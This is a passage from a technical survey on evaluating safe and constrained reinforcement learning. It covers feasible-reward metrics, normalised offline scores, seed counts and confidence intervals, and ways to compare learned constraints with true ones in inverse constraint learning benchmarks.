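Both approaches so far compare averages, so they can't show whether the reward came from safe or unsafe episodes. Feasible reward addresses this by counting only the reward the agent earned without violating the true constraint. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu et al.) describes it both as the reward an agent collects before it violates any constraint and as the reward from trajectories without a violation.

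These are different quantities. Let $t_i^*$ be the first unsafe step in episode $i$, or the end of the episode if there is none. Let $R_i$ be the episode's total reward and $C_i$ its total cost. The reward before any violation is

$$F_{\text{before}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \sum_{t<t_i^*} r_{i,t}.$$

The reward from violation-free trajectories depends on whether one divides by the number of clean episodes or by the number of all episodes:

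$$F_{\text{clean}}=\frac{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[C_i=0]\,R_i}{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[C_i=0]},\qquad F_{\text{all}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[C_i=0]\,R_i.$$

Suppose policy X runs for ten episodes. In nine, it commits a violation after collecting a reward of 600, and in the other it earns 1,000 without a violation. Policy Y earns 900 in each of ten episodes, with no violations. Policy Z collects 990 in every episode and then commits a violation on the last step.

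| Measure | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward before any violation | 640 | 900 | 990 |
| Clean episodes, averaged over clean episodes | 1,000 | 900 | undefined |
| Clean episodes, averaged over all episodes | 100 | 900 | 0 |

Averaging reward over only the episodes without violations makes X look better than Y, even though X is unsafe in nine out of ten episodes. Counting only the reward earned before the first violation ranks Z first, although Z violates the constraint in every episode. That ranking might be acceptable if a late violation is minor, but not if the delivery robot runs somebody over when it reaches the door.

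Only the average over all episodes, with violating episodes counted as zero, puts Y clearly ahead. It equals the share of clean episodes times their average reward, which for X is 0.1 × 1,000 = 100. If a paper reports that share with either the all-episode average or the clean-episode average, readers can calculate the other. Without the share, a "feasible reward" of 1,000 could come from X or from a policy that never violates a constraint.

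When rewards are negative, an agent can improve its feasible reward by breaking the rule. In the two-room task, an agent that wanders for 1,000 steps without a violation has a feasible reward of −10, while one that steps into the marked area immediately has a feasible reward close to 0. Adding a constant that makes every reward non-negative fixes this, but it also rewards the agent for staying in the episode longer.

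Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, turn a gradual version of reward before violation into a training objective. Leaving out the discount factor, they maximise the average of

$$\sum_t e^{-\lambda(c_0+c_1+\dots+c_t)}\,r_t.$$

Each violation permanently reduces the credit for that step and all later ones by an amount that depends on $\lambda$. Suppose an episode has ten steps worth 1 each, with a single violation of cost 1 on the fourth. The reward before the violation is 3. With $\lambda=0.2$, the value used for simulated walking, the score is 8.7, and it falls towards 3 as $\lambda$ grows. The theory assumes non-negative rewards, so on tasks with some negative rewards the method adds a constant during training, but the reported results use the original rewards.

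They also prove that the average of the factor $e^{-\lambda(c_0+\dots+c_t)}$ can stay fixed while the expected total cost grows without bound, because further violations barely reduce the credit of an episode that has already lost nearly all of it. Under the strict version, a second violation doesn't reduce the credit any further. Feasible reward has the same limitation. It can't distinguish one collision from a hundred in the same episode, so it needs to be accompanied by a measure of severity, such as the mean excess over the budget.

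For tasks with a clear finish, Girstl and colleagues propose a simpler measure. Their safe goal count is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[\text{goal reached in episode } i \text{ and } C_i\le d\big].$$

This metric counts the episodes in which the agent completes the task and keeps its cost within the budget, instead of measuring reward. If each step in the marked area costs 1 and the budget is 5, an agent can spend five steps there and the episode can still count as a success. The count is easy to interpret and doesn't depend on the scale of the reward, but it can't be used for open-ended tasks, such as running as far as possible, because they have no criterion for success.

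The number of safe successes over the whole of training also reflects how early a method learns. In a one-room version of the task, SafeDQN had the highest count, with 8,164 against 6,899 for TRPO-PID. By the end of training, however, TRPO-PID was reaching the goal safely in over 80% of episodes and SafeDQN in about 70%. SafeDQN's final average cost was also 5.2, just over the budget. The share of safe successes in fresh test episodes is the better metric for choosing a policy to deploy.

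### Normalised scores and the choice of budget

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy from a fixed set of recordings, with no further trial and error. Researchers in this area often use a shared collection called DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning), whose tasks have very different reward scales. Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, follow its standard scoring:

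$$R_{\text{norm}}=\frac{R_\pi-R_{\min}}{R_{\max}-R_{\min}},\qquad C_{\text{norm}}=\frac{C_\pi}{\kappa}.$$

$R_\pi$ and $C_\pi$ are the policy's average return and cost per episode, $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest returns in the recordings, and $\kappa$ is the cost limit. A policy counts as safe if its normalised cost is at most 1. A normalised reward of 0 matches the worst recording, and 1 matches the best.

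A policy can fall below that range and still pass the safety test. The method CPQ stayed within the limit on all nine driving tasks, but its normalised rewards were about −0.06, slightly worse than the worst recorded drive. On a running task with the four-legged ant, it scored −1.01 at zero cost. Averages over tasks can also hide violations. The method LSPC had an average normalised cost of 0.32 across eight tasks, well below the limit, but on one of them its cost was about twice the limit.

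Keswani and colleagues set the limit $\kappa$ at 10 for one group of tasks and 5 for the other two. At those limits, only their own method, FOCAL, and an earlier one, FISOR, were safe on all 26 tasks. Both methods learn to avoid every violation regardless of the limit, so changing $\kappa$ would change only the threshold for counting a task as safe. If the limits were halved, FOCAL would fail on 14 of the 26 tasks and FISOR on 6.

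A looser limit would turn some failures into passes. Behaviour cloning, which imitates the recordings, earned a reward of 0.96 at a cost of 9.4 on a task with a running car. It failed at the limit of 5, but at a limit of 10 it would have passed and beaten FOCAL's reward of 0.83. Whether a normalised cost falls below 1 therefore depends on the chosen limit as well as the policy, so anyone comparing two papers should multiply each normalised cost by its limit to recover the original cost.

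*Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same collection but tests each trained policy at several cost limits. The policy takes the desired return and cost as inputs, so a user can ask for a stricter limit without retraining. Testing at several limits is more demanding than testing at one, because the policy has to change its behaviour as the limit changes.

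Their theory suggests why a policy that succeeds at one limit may not succeed at another. For policies of this kind, they bound the gap between the requested and actual results. The bound grows with $1/\alpha_F+2$, where $\alpha_F$ is the minimum probability that the recorded behaviour achieves the requested combination of return and cost. If $\alpha_F$ falls from 10% to 1%, the expression rises from 12 to 102. Recordings that combine a high return with a very low cost tend to be rare, so the guarantee is weakest for the requests users would most like to make.

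The choice of budget also affects how much reward an agent appears to give up for safety. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPOLag with budgets of 15, 25 and 35. It adapted to each one, but tightening the budget by 10 reduced reward much more than loosening it by 10 increased it. A comparison at a single budget wouldn't show how reward changes with the budget, which is often what a designer most needs to know. A plot of reward against several budgets, with costs in their original units, would give readers more information than any single combined score.

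### How many runs and episodes are enough

All these scores are estimates with two sources of error. Episodes vary even under the same policy, and retraining the same method with a different random seed produces a different policy. Running more test episodes reduces only the first source of error.

Suppose a policy's episode costs average 22 against a budget of 25, with a standard deviation of 30. With 20 test episodes, the 95% confidence interval is about 22 ± 13. With 128 episodes it narrows to 22 ± 5, which still includes costs above the budget. It would take about 400 episodes to reduce the margin to 3.

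For variation between training runs, the usual 95% interval extends on either side of the mean by

$$h=t_{n-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n},$$

where $n$ is the number of runs, $s$ is the standard deviation between them and $t_{n-1}$ is a multiplier that is large when there are few runs. The margin $h$ is 2.5 standard deviations with three runs, 1.2 with five, 0.7 with ten and 0.5 with twenty.

Tomilin and colleagues measured this by training every method with 20 seeds on the easiest level of each task. On average, the margin was about 90% of the mean with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five, and it shrank slowly after that. They chose ten seeds, which left margins of around 5% on the easiest tasks and 30% on the hardest. Even 5% of a cost of 25 is more than 1, so the difference between 24.9 and 25.1 that decided the navigation task earlier is well within that margin.

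A small number of seeds can also give false confidence. On two tasks, the interval from three seeds was narrower than the one from twenty because the first three runs happened to agree. The experimenters could not have known from those runs alone that the agreement was due to chance.

The main text describes the scores as averages over 128 evaluation episodes of the final policy, but an appendix describes them as totals from episodes run during training. The difference matters because an agent usually adds random variation to its actions during training, which can change both reward and cost.

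Many studies use less data. Keswani and colleagues, for example, use three seeds with 20 episodes each. On one task, where a car drives to a series of goals, FOCAL's normalised cost averaged 0.65, with a standard deviation of 1.10 between runs. Since costs can't be negative, one of the three trained policies must have had a cost of about 1.9 times the limit, while the other two had almost none. The average passes the safety test even though one policy failed it.

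Milosevic and colleagues report a similarly fragile pass on a navigation task with a limit of 25. One of their methods exceeded the limit after one million training steps but averaged 23.3 ± 11.4 after three million.

Some authors report the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the results and averages the rest, so that a few odd runs don't dominate a comparison. This makes sense for reward, where a single lucky run can make a method look better than it is. For cost, it discards the worst runs, which a safety test should find. In a three-room version of the task, Girstl and colleagues report an interquartile mean cost of 5.8 for SafeDSR, close to the budget of 5. The ordinary mean was 26.0, and the spread between the ten runs implies that one had a cost of around 200. They give both figures in an appendix, but the main comparison uses the interquartile mean.

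More seeds can't correct for uneven tuning. Tomilin and colleagues ranked FOCOPS first on the block-pushing task at all three difficulty levels. They later varied the settings on the easiest level, using three seeds and shorter training runs. One standard setting limits how far each update can change the policy. Lowering it from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the rewards of PPOLag, PPOPID and P3O to about 81, up from between 25 and 34. FOCOPS doesn't use that setting, and its best reward in the same trials was 53.5.

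## Judging a learned constraint by the policy trained on it

Researchers usually test a learned constraint indirectly. They build a true constraint into a simulator, train an expert to obey it, and give the learner the expert's demonstrations but not the constraint. The learner infers a constraint, and a training algorithm searches for the best policy that obeys that constraint. The researchers then score the policy on task reward and on violations of the true constraint.

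The approach is popular because a learned constraint is often a neural network with many inputs (113 for one simulated ant), which nobody can compare with a written rule by eye. Counting the policy's violations is much easier, but the count measures the policy's behavior and reflects the quality of the constraint only under certain conditions.

### What the test assumes

The training algorithm has to be able to find a good policy when given a good constraint. Liu and colleagues found that this can fail while building the highway task in their benchmark. They tried requiring a gap of 60 metres to other cars, which is the recommended two seconds at the traffic's average speed. An agent trained on that exact rule kept its distance by driving off the road, so a learner that inferred the rule perfectly would have scored just as badly. Speed limits of 30 and 35 metres per second failed because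 many of the recorded cars were already going faster when the episode began. The researchers settled on a 20-metre gap and a limit of 40 metres per second, which are less realistic but achievable.

This test is also informative only if the constraint affects the task. If the most rewarding behaviour is already safe, a learned constraint that forbids nothing gets a perfect score. Even when the constraint does affect the task, the score may not depend much on the exact position of the learned boundary. In the benchmark's "half-cheetah" task, a two-legged robot earns reward for the distance it covers and finds it easier to run backward, but it must not go further back than −3. The safe solution is to run forward, away from the boundary, so learned boundaries at −3 and −1 should produce much the same policy. On a version of this task, Zhang and colleagues, who learn constraints partly from simulated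 alternatives to the expert's path, estimated the boundary at −2.98. A competing method estimated it at −1.23, but this larger error might barely affect the policy's score.

The benchmark's pendulum task requires a far more precise learned boundary. A cart balancing a pole earns 0.1 for each step it spends to the right of zero and 1 for each step it spends to the left of −0.01, and the true boundary is at −0.015. The learned boundary has to fall within a strip 0.005 wide, or the cart will either violate the constraint or earn less reward.

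Finally, the experimenter has to know the true constraint. Nobody knows exactly which rules human drivers follow, so Liu and colleagues couldn't use the recorded drivers as experts. Instead, they imposed their own rules and trained an artificial driver to obey them among the recorded traffic. If they had used real drivers who keep a 30-metre gap and scored the result against a 20-metre rule, a learner that correctly inferred the drivers' rule would have looked over-restrictive.

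### An ignorant agent and an informed one

Training two extra agents can show whether a task is suitable. One ignores the constraint and maximizes reward. If it rarely violates the constraint, the task can't test constraint learning. The other trains on the true constraint. If it often violates the constraint or can't do the task, a poor score for a learned constraint may be due to the training algorithm. Both agents have to be trained with the same algorithm as the policy under test.

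With $V$ for the violation rate, the three results fit on one scale:

$$G=\frac{V_{\text{ignorant}}-V_{\text{learned}}}{V_{\text{ignorant}}-V_{\text{informed}}}.$$

Suppose the ignorant agent violates the constraint in 90% of episodes and the policy trained on the learned constraint does so in 30%. If the informed agent's rate is 10%, $G$ is 0.75, meaning the learned constraint achieved 75% of the reduction in violations that the informed agent did. If the informed agent's rate is also 30%, $G$ is 1, and knowing the true constraint would not have reduced violations further. If the ignorant and informed agents have nearly the same rate, the denominator is close to zero and the task is unsuitable for this metric. Reward must be compared separately, because a robot that stands still can score above 1 by violating the constraint less often than the informed agent.

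Zhang and colleagues' maze experiments show why the informed agent is useful. They gave a path planner the true obstacles, and the simulated robot still spent 1.8% of its time steps inside them in one maze and 6% in another, because the controller following the path cut corners. In the first maze, their method, CF-KKT, learned a constraint that led to violations on 4.2% of steps, compared with 17.4% for an earlier method, ICSDICE. ICSDICE's violation rate is about four times CF-KKT's, but more than six times when the informed agent's 1.8% is subtracted from both.

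The informed planner's return is also a useful reference. It was −58.2 in that maze, while ICSDICE's was −45.8. A policy with a much higher return than one planned around the true obstacles has probably taken a shortcut through them. In another maze, an imitation method called IQ-Learn violated the constraint on only 0.1% of steps, compared with 3.2% for the informed planner. But it reached the goal from only 5 of 20 starting points, compared with 19 for the planner.

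The informed agent doesn't set a strict upper limit on performance. Liu and colleagues report that policies trained on learned constraints sometimes outperformed it on easier tasks, because the informed agent's training can also end in a mediocre policy.

### The benchmark that set the practice

Before Liu and colleagues presented their benchmark at a 2023 conference, most authors built their own test environments. The benchmark provided five simulated robots with limits on their position, and the highway task with either a speed or a distance rule. The experts were agents trained on the true constraint, and the experimenters discarded any expert episode that violated it.

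Liu and colleagues compared four methods. GACL adapts adversarial imitation learning, in which a classifier learns to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the agent's, and subtracts a penalty from the reward when the agent behaves unlike the expert. BC2L trains a similar classifier but uses it as a constraint. MECL is the maximum-entropy ICRL method of Anwar and colleagues. VICRL, Liu and colleagues' own method, learns a probability distribution over possible constraints instead of a single constraint.

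Each entry below gives the feasible reward, then the share of test episodes with any violation. Both are averaged over 100 test runs, with five training seeds for the robots and three for the highway.

| Task | GACL | BC2L | MECL | VICRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 3,478; 0% | 870; 47% | 3,025; 40% | 3,806; 0% |
| Ant | 7,214; 0% | 11,956; 0% | 8,546; 0% | 13,670; 2% |
| Pendulum | 0.85; 100% | 5.73; 58% | 1.02; 73% | 6.64; 39% |
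| Walker | 28; 0% | 49; 0% | 127; 19% | 93; 7% |
| Swimmer | 578; 42% | 142; 84% | 64; 88% | 191; 59% |
| Highway, speed | −19.1; 14% | −0.3; 33% | 1.0; 31% | −0.9; 24% |
| Highway, distance | −17.0; 19% | 3.8; 33% | 2.2; 41% | 4.6; 31% |

(The pendulum row settles which kind of feasible reward the authors computed. GACL violated the constraint in every episode and still scored 0.85, so the figure must include reward earned before the first violation.)

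VICRL did best overall, but methods often rank differently on reward and constraint violations. On the walker task, MECL had the most reward and the most violations, VICRL was second-highest on both, and GACL had no violations but earned very little reward. BC2L also had no violations and earned more than GACL, so it is clearly the better of the two on this task. The choice among BC2L, VICRL and MECL depends on how bad a violation is.

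All four may have failed to learn to walk. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a later study of the walker task, set reward targets of 1,000 to 2,000 and measured how many demonstrations its method needed to reach them. Its episodes were twice as long, but that can't account for a gap of this size. A robot that hardly moves won't back into a forbidden region, so GACL's 0% is weak evidence about the quality of its constraint.

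GACL also had the fewest violations on the highway, but its car left the road much more often than the other methods' cars did. None of the methods reliably prevented collisions, which the violation rate doesn't count. When Liu and colleagues imposed the speed and distance rules together, violation rates stayed about the same but rewards fell considerably.

The paper marks MECL's reward on the walker task as significantly higher than VICRL's, with a p-value of 0.03. But MECL's mean reward is 127 with a standard deviation of 52, and VICRL's is 93 with a standard deviation of 94. If those are deviations between the five training runs, as the paper's description implies, the 95% intervals run from about 60 to 190 for MECL and from −20 to 210 for VICRL. The small p-value comes from comparing 100 test runs of one trained policy with 100 of another for each of five seeds, then averaging the five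 p-values. This shows that particular pairs of policies differ, but not that the methods do. If MECL clearly won with three seeds and VICRL with the other two, a two-sided test would give a small p-value for every seed, so the average would also be small.

The main results table also leaves out both the ignorant and the informed agent. Liu and colleagues trained both and used them to choose the constraints, but a reader of the table can't tell how much of the pendulum's 39% violation rate is due to a wrong constraint.

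### Bad demonstrations and noisy robots

Liu and colleagues made some demonstrations unsafe by inserting random actions during recording. At contamination levels of 20%, 50% and 80% on the half-cheetah, performance declined most for GACL and BC2L. MECL was the most robust, although its performance dropped sharply at 80%.

In a separate experiment, the authors added random noise to the robots' motion at each step. The methods tolerated noise up to a level of about 0.1. Moderate noise even reduced the violation rates of MECL and BC2L, which the authors attribute to stricter learned constraints. The true constraint hadn't changed, so the stricter estimates weren't necessarily more accurate, although violation rates fell.

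### Good scores from copying the expert

A constraint can produce a good policy by forbidding everything the expert didn't do. Liu and colleagues saw a milder form of this in small grid-worlds, where they could draw the learned constraint on a map. Three of the four methods produced policies that closely matched the expert's, yet in most cases the learned constraint covered a larger area than the true one. MECL and VICRL penalize the size of the constraint, but the penalty had little effect.

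An extreme version doesn't learn a constraint function. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* describes an earlier proposal to treat all unseen behaviour as unsafe and restrict the agent to mixtures of the demonstrated trajectories. This is a reasonable way to stay safe on a task the expert has already demonstrated. With a competent expert, it would also do well on the standard test, but it wouldn't show which undemonstrated behaviour is dangerous.

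The learned constraint may also include states from which the expert's robot could no longer avoid failure. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) argues that inverse constraint learning in general approximates the set of these states. Forbidding them does no harm while the robot stays the same, so the standard test doesn't penalize a constraint that includes them.

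A learned constraint that only traces the expert's path should do badly when the task changes, while one that locates the actual hazard has a chance of working. *ILCL* (2025), which learns rules about the order and timing of events, trains new policies in unseen environments, ten for one task and four for each of two others. It also runs 1,000 test episodes per policy, enough to detect violations that occur in less than 1% of episodes. Anwar and colleagues went further and moved a learned constraint to a different robot.

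### The training algorithm as a confound

In 2024, Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argued that much of the machinery of ICRL is unnecessary. Write $J(\pi,f)$ for the average total of $f$ over an episode under policy $\pi$, and $\pi_E$ for the expert. ICRL with a Lagrangian method then solves

$$\max_{c}\ \max_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \min_{\pi}\ \big[J(\pi_E,\,r-\lambda c)-J(\pi,\,r-\lambda c)\big].$$

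This looks for the cost function $c$ and weight $\lambda$ that make the expert closest to optimal. The two appear only as the product $\lambda c$. If the learner can represent every positive multiple of a cost function, $\lambda$ is unnecessary, because $c$ with a weight of 3 is the same as $3c$ with a weight of 1. The problem is then ordinary inverse reinforcement learning with a known task reward and a learned penalty.

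A classifier whose output lies between 0 and 1 doesn't meet this condition, because its output can't be scaled up indefinitely. Hugessen and colleagues therefore use a network whose output has no upper limit and add a term that keeps the learned cost small on the expert's behaviour. Their full method, IRL-Plus, also estimates future reward and future cost with separate networks and periodically resets the last layer during training.

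They tested it on the benchmark's five robots, with five seeds and 5 million training steps each. Averaged across the robots, IRL-Plus had significantly higher feasible reward than MECL on all four summary statistics and significantly fewer violations on three. The results for individual robots were much noisier, and on two of the five, the confidence intervals for the two methods overlapped on both metrics. They also excluded VICRL, the strongest method in the original benchmark, because it uses Bayesian inference.

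IRL-Plus trains its policies with SAC, which reuses past experience, whereas MECL uses PPO, which learns from fresh experience. This difference means the experiment doesn't show that the simpler formulation caused the improvement. Hugessen and colleagues also tried MECL with SAC, using six combinations of learning rates, but none worked consistently across the robots. MECL's scores were therefore very different with another training algorithm, even though its approach to constraint learning was the same. The researchers acknowledge that they can't conclude that inverse reinforcement learning is always better, but the results do show that a Lagrangian method isn't essential for good scores on these tasks.

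Hugessen and colleagues also repeated the half-cheetah test with unsafe demonstrations. GACL earned no feasible reward. IRL-Plus earned more than MECL at all three contamination levels, but the difference was significant only at 20% contamination. Both had violation rates near zero. This is odd because MECL had violated the constraint in 40% of episodes in the original benchmark, even with clean demonstrations. One possible reason is that Hugessen and colleagues report interquartile means, which can hide one unsafe policy out of five.

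Replacing constraints with penalties faces a theoretical objection. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) proves that in some constrained problems, any reward that inverse reinforcement learning infers can have an unsafe optimal policy. For example, suppose a soft constraint limits expected cost to 25, a fast route earns 10 at a cost of 50, and a slow route earns 4 at no cost. The best policy takes each route half the time. A penalty can make this policy optimal only by subtracting 6 from the fast route's reward, so that both routes earn the same. But then always taking the fast route is also optimal, at twice the budget.

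Experiments on the benchmark's robots can't settle this, because the robots' position limits are hard and the expert has no reason to mix safe and unsafe behaviour. Hugessen and colleagues point out that the learned penalty can still be used, with a new weight, as a cost function in a new constrained problem. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also ask whether the constraint can be incorporated into the reward. They report a trade-off between the simplicity of that approach and how well the result generalizes.

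### Choosing how strict the constraint should be

If stricter constraints lower both violations and reward, a method's score depends partly on how cautious it is. CA-ICRL, a method by Subramanian and colleagues, lets the user control this caution by choosing a confidence level. It is designed to learn a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that probability.

The method estimates a distribution over the probability that each trajectory is safe, then uses a low value from this distribution instead of the mean. Suppose the distribution is Beta(8, 2), which has a mean of 0.80. At 70% confidence the method uses 0.75, because there is a 70% chance that the true probability is higher. At 90% confidence it uses 0.63. More demonstrations narrow the distribution, so the method can permit more behaviour at the same confidence. For example, Beta(80, 20) has the same mean, but its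 90% confidence value is about 0.75.

The experiments used the benchmark's seven tasks, with noise added to the robots' motion, and repeated the training 50 times instead of three or five. At 70% confidence, the violation rate fell below 30% on every robot except the pendulum, where all the methods still performed poorly. On the walker, raising the confidence from 30% to 90% reduced both violations and reward. At 80% confidence, increasing the demonstrations from 100 to 300 raised the reward while violations stayed below 20%.

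The 70% confidence setting concerns how often the learned constraint is strict enough, whereas the violation rate measures how often the policy breaks the true constraint. A violation rate below 30% therefore doesn't confirm that the setting works, although Subramanian and colleagues take it as confirmation. If only 40% of the learned constraints were strict enough and led to no violations, and policies trained on the rest broke the true constraint in a third of episodes, the overall violation rate would be 20%, even though far fewer than 70% of the constraints were strict enough. The experiment does show that the setting moves behaviour in the intended direction, which lets users compare methods at several levels of caution.

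### Human demonstrations and newer robot results

All these robot experiments used artificial experts. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, instead collected 40 demonstrations per task from a person steering simulated robots with a keyboard. The tasks involve reaching goals, circling inside a boundary, pressing buttons and pushing a box.

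SafeQIL never produces an explicit constraint, so only the policy's behaviour can be scored. The method estimates how likely each state is to appear in the demonstrations. In unfamiliar states, it limits the agent's estimate of future reward to roughly what the expert could expect from a similar demonstrated state. The agent can still explore, but it has less incentive to enter unfamiliar states.

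The table gives average reward and total safety cost over 40 test episodes and three seeds. SAC with no constraint is the ignorant agent, and SAC-GAIL only imitates the demonstrations.

| Task | SAC, no constraint | SafeQIL | VICRL | SAC-GAIL | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 27.5; 49 | 5.3; 34 | 21.9; 63 | 7.2; 45 | 11.4; 0 |
| Circle | 58.8; 392 | 27.1; 29 | 26.3; 5 | 11.9; 34 | 24.3; 0 |
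| Button | 19.5; 299 | −3.8; 70 | −14.1; 35 | 0.1; 98 | 14.1; 0 |
| Push | 1.5; 245 | −0.6; 57 | −9.1; 56 | 0.8; 88 | 7.5; 0 |

SafeQIL reduced cost on every task, but its reward was negative on two of them, and its cost stayed well above the human's, which was zero. Papadopoulos and Vouros rank the methods by the percentage of cost removed divided by the percentage of reward lost, both relative to unconstrained SAC. On the goal task, SafeQIL removed 30% of the cost and lost 81% of the reward, for a ratio of 0.38, the best of any method. The ratio is hard to interpret on the pushing task because unconstrained SAC earned a reward of only 1.5, so VICRL's reward of −9.1 counts as a loss of 703%.

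The comparison also favours methods built on SAC. VICRL and the original ICRL method both use PPO. On the button task, ICRL with its best settings had a cost of 222, which is 26% lower than SAC's 299 but 52% lower than the 460 for PPO without a constraint at the same settings. On the goal task, ICRL and VICRL had higher costs than SAC but similar costs to PPO, which suggests that their constraints had little effect there.

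The experiments don't include an agent trained on the true cost. The human's performance shows that the tasks can be done safely, but not that SAC or PPO could learn to do them safely. On the pushing task, even the agent free to ignore safety earned only a fifth of the human's reward, so some of the failure there is probably due to training. The authors also tuned all the methods to improve the trade-off between reward and cost, which someone with only the demonstrations couldn't do because it requires the true cost.

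Increasing the number of demonstrations from 40 to 320 generally made the results worse for both SafeQIL and its competitors. The authors suspect that the demonstrator's strategy drifted between recording sessions, leaving the methods with conflicting examples. In Subramanian and colleagues' experiments, where the expert was a trained policy, more demonstrations helped. Results from artificial experts may therefore overstate how much human data will help.

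In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported the newest results on robots like those in the 2023 benchmark. They trained policies from recordings alone, with ten seeds per task. On the blocked ant, CF-KKT averaged 15 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode, compared with 82 for ICSDICE, and earned slightly more reward. On a hopping robot, CF-KKT averaged 18 unsafe steps and ICSDICE averaged 111. CF-KKT learned its constraint from 50,000 steps of safe expert data, while ICSDICE also had 200,000 steps from policies that might have been unsafe.

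These figures count unsafe steps, so they can't be compared with the 2023 violation rates, which count episodes. The robot comparison shows a large improvement over ICSDICE, but unlike the maze experiments, it has no informed agent, so it doesn't show how many of the remaining violations a perfect constraint would prevent.

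## Comparing a learned constraint with the true one

An experimenter who built the true constraint into a simulator can also compare the learned constraint with it state by state, without training a policy, so failures of the training algorithm don't affect the score. The simplest case is a grid in which each cell is either forbidden or safe.

A learned constraint can make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a safe cell that it forbids, and a false negative is a forbidden cell that it permits. If $U$ is the set of cells that the true constraint forbids and $\hat U$ is the set that the learned constraint forbids, the common scores are

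$$\text{precision}=\frac{|\hat U\cap U|}{|\hat U|},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{|\hat U\cap U|}{|U|},\qquad \text{overlap}=\frac{|\hat U\cap U|}{|\hat U\cup U|}.$$

Precision is the share of learned prohibitions that are correct, and recall is the share of real prohibitions that the learner found. Overlap, which most papers call intersection over union (IoU), falls when the learner adds a false prohibition or misses a real one, and equals 1 only when the learned and true prohibited regions are identical.

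Gaurav and colleagues use the constraint mean squared error instead. This is the average squared difference between the learned cost $\hat c$ and the true cost $c$ over a uniform grid $G$ of states and actions:

$$\mathrm{CMSE}=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{(s,a)\in G}\big(\hat c(s,a)-c(s,a)\big)^2.$$

Suppose 10 of 100 cells are forbidden, with a true cost of 1 in those cells and 0 elsewhere. A learned constraint marks 25 cells as forbidden, including 9 of the 10 that are, so it has 16 false positives and one false negative.

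| Learned constraint | Precision | Recall | Overlap | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags 25 cells, 9 correctly | 0.36 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| Forbids nothing | undefined | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Forbids everything | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The constraint that forbids nothing has a lower squared error than the one that identifies nine of the ten hazards. When most cells are safe, a learner can get a low error by labeling every cell safe. An output of 0.1 for every cell has an even lower error, 0.09, although it doesn't indicate where the hazards are.

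Squared error also weights a missed hazard and a needless prohibition equally. If a missed hazard is more than about 1.8 times as bad as a needless prohibition, the constraint that flags 25 cells is better.

### What counts as a low error

If a share $p$ of the grid is forbidden, a constraint that forbids nothing has an error of $p$, and the best constant output has an error of $p(1-p)$. Any reported error should be compared with both.

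In Gaurav and colleagues' ant and half-cheetah tasks, the grid has 101 positions from −5 to 5, and the robot must not go below −1. The true constraint forbids 40 of those positions, so a constraint that forbids nothing would score 0.40. The ICRL method of Anwar and colleagues scored 0.41 on the ant task, slightly worse than forbidding nothing.

In one of the cart-pole tasks, the cart may not be pushed further outward once it is 1 unit or more from the centre. This forbids 30 of the grid's 98 combinations of position and action. The paper's own method, ICL, had an error of 0.08, compared with 0.27 for ICRL and 0.25 for GAIL-Constraint, a method adapted from imitation learning. ICRL and GAIL-Constraint did better than forbidding nothing, which would give an error of 0.31, but worse than a network that output 0.31 for every combination, which would give 0.21.

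These baselines depend on where the grid ends. Extending the ant's grid from 5 to 15 would add 100 safe positions and cut the error from forbidding nothing from 0.40 to 0.20, even though the constraint stays the same. Errors from papers that use different grids are therefore not comparable.

A high error could also mean that the network is too small to represent the true constraint. Gaurav and colleagues checked this by training networks directly on the true constraint. The network from their main experiments, with two hidden layers, reached an error of 0.00 on all six tasks, so its errors there come from inference. For a network with one hidden layer, the lowest errors on the two grid-worlds were 0.06 and 0.09.

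Doubling both the budget and every cost leaves a constraint unchanged but raises its squared error, which is one reason to use distances that ignore differences that don't affect the constraint. Gaurav and colleagues avoid some of this ambiguity by fixing the budget before learning. But when they raised the assumed budget from 0.99 to 2.99 and 5.99 in the grid-worlds, the learner assigned high costs to more cells and the error rose.

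### Which states to weight

A uniform grid gives a cell that no agent ever enters as much weight as one on the shortest route to the goal. A weighted error replaces the equal weights with $w(s,a)$, which sum to 1:

$$E_w=\sum_{(s,a)\in G} w(s,a)\,\big(\hat c(s,a)-c(s,a)\big)^2.$$

An evaluator can give the forbidden cells half the total weight, however few there are, or weight each cell by how often some agent visits it. Suppose an agent that ignores the constraint spends 40% of its steps in the ten forbidden cells, spread evenly across them, while the expert never enters them. Both agents spend 5% of their steps in the 16 safe cells that the learned constraint wrongly flags.

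| Weighting | Flags 25 cells | Forbids nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Every cell equally | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Half the weight on forbidden cells | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| Visits by an agent that ignores the constraint | 0.09 | 0.40 |
| Visits by the expert | 0.05 | 0 |

Weighting errors by how often the expert visits each cell is a poor way to find missed hazards. A safe expert never enters a forbidden cell, so a constraint that permits every forbidden cell can still get a perfect score. Using the visits of an agent that ignores the constraint puts weight on the hazards it enters in pursuit of reward. However, these weights are specific to one task, because an agent with a different goal would visit different cells. Reporting precision and recall alongside any weighted error lets readers see which kind of mistake produced it.

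### False positives for soft constraints

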